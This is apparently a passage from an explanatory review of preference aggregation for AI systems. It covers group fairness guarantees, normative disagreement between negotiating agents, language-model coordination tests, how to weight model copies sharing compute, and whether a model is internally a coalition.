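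A guarantee for the whole population doesn't cover each group within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the fact that a chatbot can give different people different answers. If half the users value only one answer and half value only another, any single policy gives an average utility of one half, but a chatbot with access to each user's group can give everyone a utility of 1. Their method gives every group on a list the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 28 percent more utility from the best single policy for that group, compared with 8 percent under the new method.

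Here someone has to choose the groups explicitly, and a minority that isn't on the list gets no guarantee of its own. Dividing people into smaller groups also requires more data. But this approach removes many conflicts that a single reward would have to settle, since people who get different answers don't need to compromise. Halpern and colleagues mention that taking it too far, by tailoring answers to each user, may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Tailoring also can't settle disputes about answers that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help someone write a misleading advertisement.

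### Agents from different developers

Two companies may each train an agent to negotiate for them without anyone choosing a common objective. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, showed how this can go wrong even if both companies want a fair deal. In their main example, two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

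| Joint plan | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A different plan is best in each of the last three columns. If one agent maximises the sum and the other maximises the lower payoff, they choose different composers and both get nothing.

The dispute is about units. Halving the first player's payoffs makes the two players' payoffs 2 and 1 for Bach and 1 and 2 for Stravinsky, so neither player has a stronger claim. The coin toss then maximizes both the lower payoff and the product of the payoffs, while the sum is the same for every plan. Two developers who agreed that the payoffs have no common unit could therefore agree on the coin toss.

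Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually cooperated. In lopsided games like this one, cooperation fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In a more complex game with coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

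One remedy tested in experiments is to give an agent several acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to follow a different one, the agent picks again from its list. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Ana's agent accepts either maximizing the total payoff or dividing it more equally, and Ben's accepts only the more equal division, they settle on the one Ben prefers. Developers therefore have a reason to make their agents inflexible, though two inflexible agents may end up with nothing. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs, which rival companies would often hide.

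Tests suggest that coordination is still difficult for language models. In the *GT-HarmBench* (2026) scenarios that have the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky, models that could not communicate settled on the same option 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models coordinated better over repeated rounds of such a game, but much worse when their prompts gave them selfish personalities. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the level of cooperation varies by model provider and generation.

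Agents that communicate can still agree on inefficient or unfair deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. It judged deals partly by the product of the two sides' gains, each measured as a fraction of the largest possible total gain. An even split of that total scores 0.25. The pass mark was 0.20, which a 72 to 28 split of the same total just reaches. The models had little trouble reaching agreement but much more trouble reaching deals that were both efficient and fair.

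Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, gave agents different values more directly. Two language models debated for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One drew on documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory. The other had no framework, or was given instructions or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. The final allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's proposal met, and the agent with a framework reduced its partner's bias but didn't remove it. But agents didn't consistently follow the framework they were given, so telling a model to maximise the lowest utility doesn't guarantee that it will.

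None of these newer tests trains rival language models on different welfare functions and pairs them, so the evidence on that problem still comes from the much simpler agents of 2021. If one company deployed both negotiators, it could give them the same function and avoid the failure, but it would still have to decide whose idea of fairness to use.

### Many copies of one model

Suppose Ana and Ben share a computing cluster with 120 hours available. Ana paid for 80 of the hours and Ben for 40. Each runs a copy of the same model, and each person's copies want only to finish that person's work. If the cluster maximises Nash welfare, with utility proportional to hours and no hours as the zero point, each side's share equals its weight. Ben's hours then depend on what carries the weight:

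| Weight per | One copy each | Ben runs three copies | Ben splits his three copies between two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Registered owner | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Hour paid for | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Giving each copy equal weight rewards copying without limit and penalizes merging. Ben would lose 30 hours if he merged his three copies into one. A weighted sum is even more sensitive to the number of copies. If each copy's utility is the number of hours its owner gets, Ben receives all 120 hours as soon as he runs more copies than Ana. The case for giving each copy equal weight would be stronger if each had interests of its own that mattered morally, but someone could still create claims on the cluster at will.

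On the internet, computers that follow the standard protocol for avoiding congestion already end up with equal shares of a busy link, as Elokda and colleagues describe. A user who can pass off one computer as several would get several shares. Proposals to let internet providers charge for priority met strong public opposition in the United States, so letting money decide also has a political drawback.

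Assigning weight per owner rather than per agent removes the reward for copying agents but rewards owners for registering extra companies. It also discourages genuine mergers, as in the joint-bargaining paradox. It works best where owners are people with verified identities, as in Elokda and colleagues' proposal for tokens that nobody can buy or sell.

When weight is proportional to the hours paid for, no one gains by splitting or merging. With a single resource, however, this rule only gives Ana and Ben what they paid for, and someone who paid nothing gets nothing. It does more with several resources, such as processors and memory, because each side can trade for what it needs most. Elokda and colleagues point out that designers can give people one budget for several resources or a separate budget for each. One budget lets a person who seldom travels use more electricity, while separate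 budgets are fair within each resource but don't allow such exchanges.

How much weight copies of a model should get depends on whose interests they represent. If a hundred copies all work for one company, they represent one interest, and their number shouldn't matter. If each copy serves a different customer, they represent a hundred interests, and counting them as one agent because they share a model would take away most of the customers' influence.

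We also can't assume that identical copies will act as one agent. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play games without communicating. Knowing the other player was a copy helped in some games where both wanted the same thing, but it hurt in games where they had to choose differently, because both tended to reason their way to the same choice. An owner can easily fix this by numbering the copies. Shared mistakes are harder to fix, and because of them, copies that pool their gains and losses will spread less risk than independent agents would.

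### Whether a single model is a coalition

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on agents as probability distributions, has suggested thinking of any intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate on agreed terms. If that were true of AI systems, the questions about weights and mergers would arise inside a single model as well as between models.

This is still a hypothesis. The paper's theorems don't test it. The experiments with several rewards or several learners don't either, because the designers built in the separate interests.

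Some coalitions inside a model could be detected from its behaviour. Parts that multiplied their utilities would sometimes prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes, as Ana and Ben did when choosing a city, and a maximiser of expected utility never would. If a model gave up some reward to toss a coin between two tasks, that would be mild evidence of bargaining inside it, though a preference for variety could also explain it. But parts that added their utilities with fixed weights could not be detected this way, because by Harsanyi's theorem their joint choices look exactly like those of one agent. Researchers would have to look inside the network for components with separate goals, and check that strengthening one shifts the model's choices as giving its goal a larger weight would.
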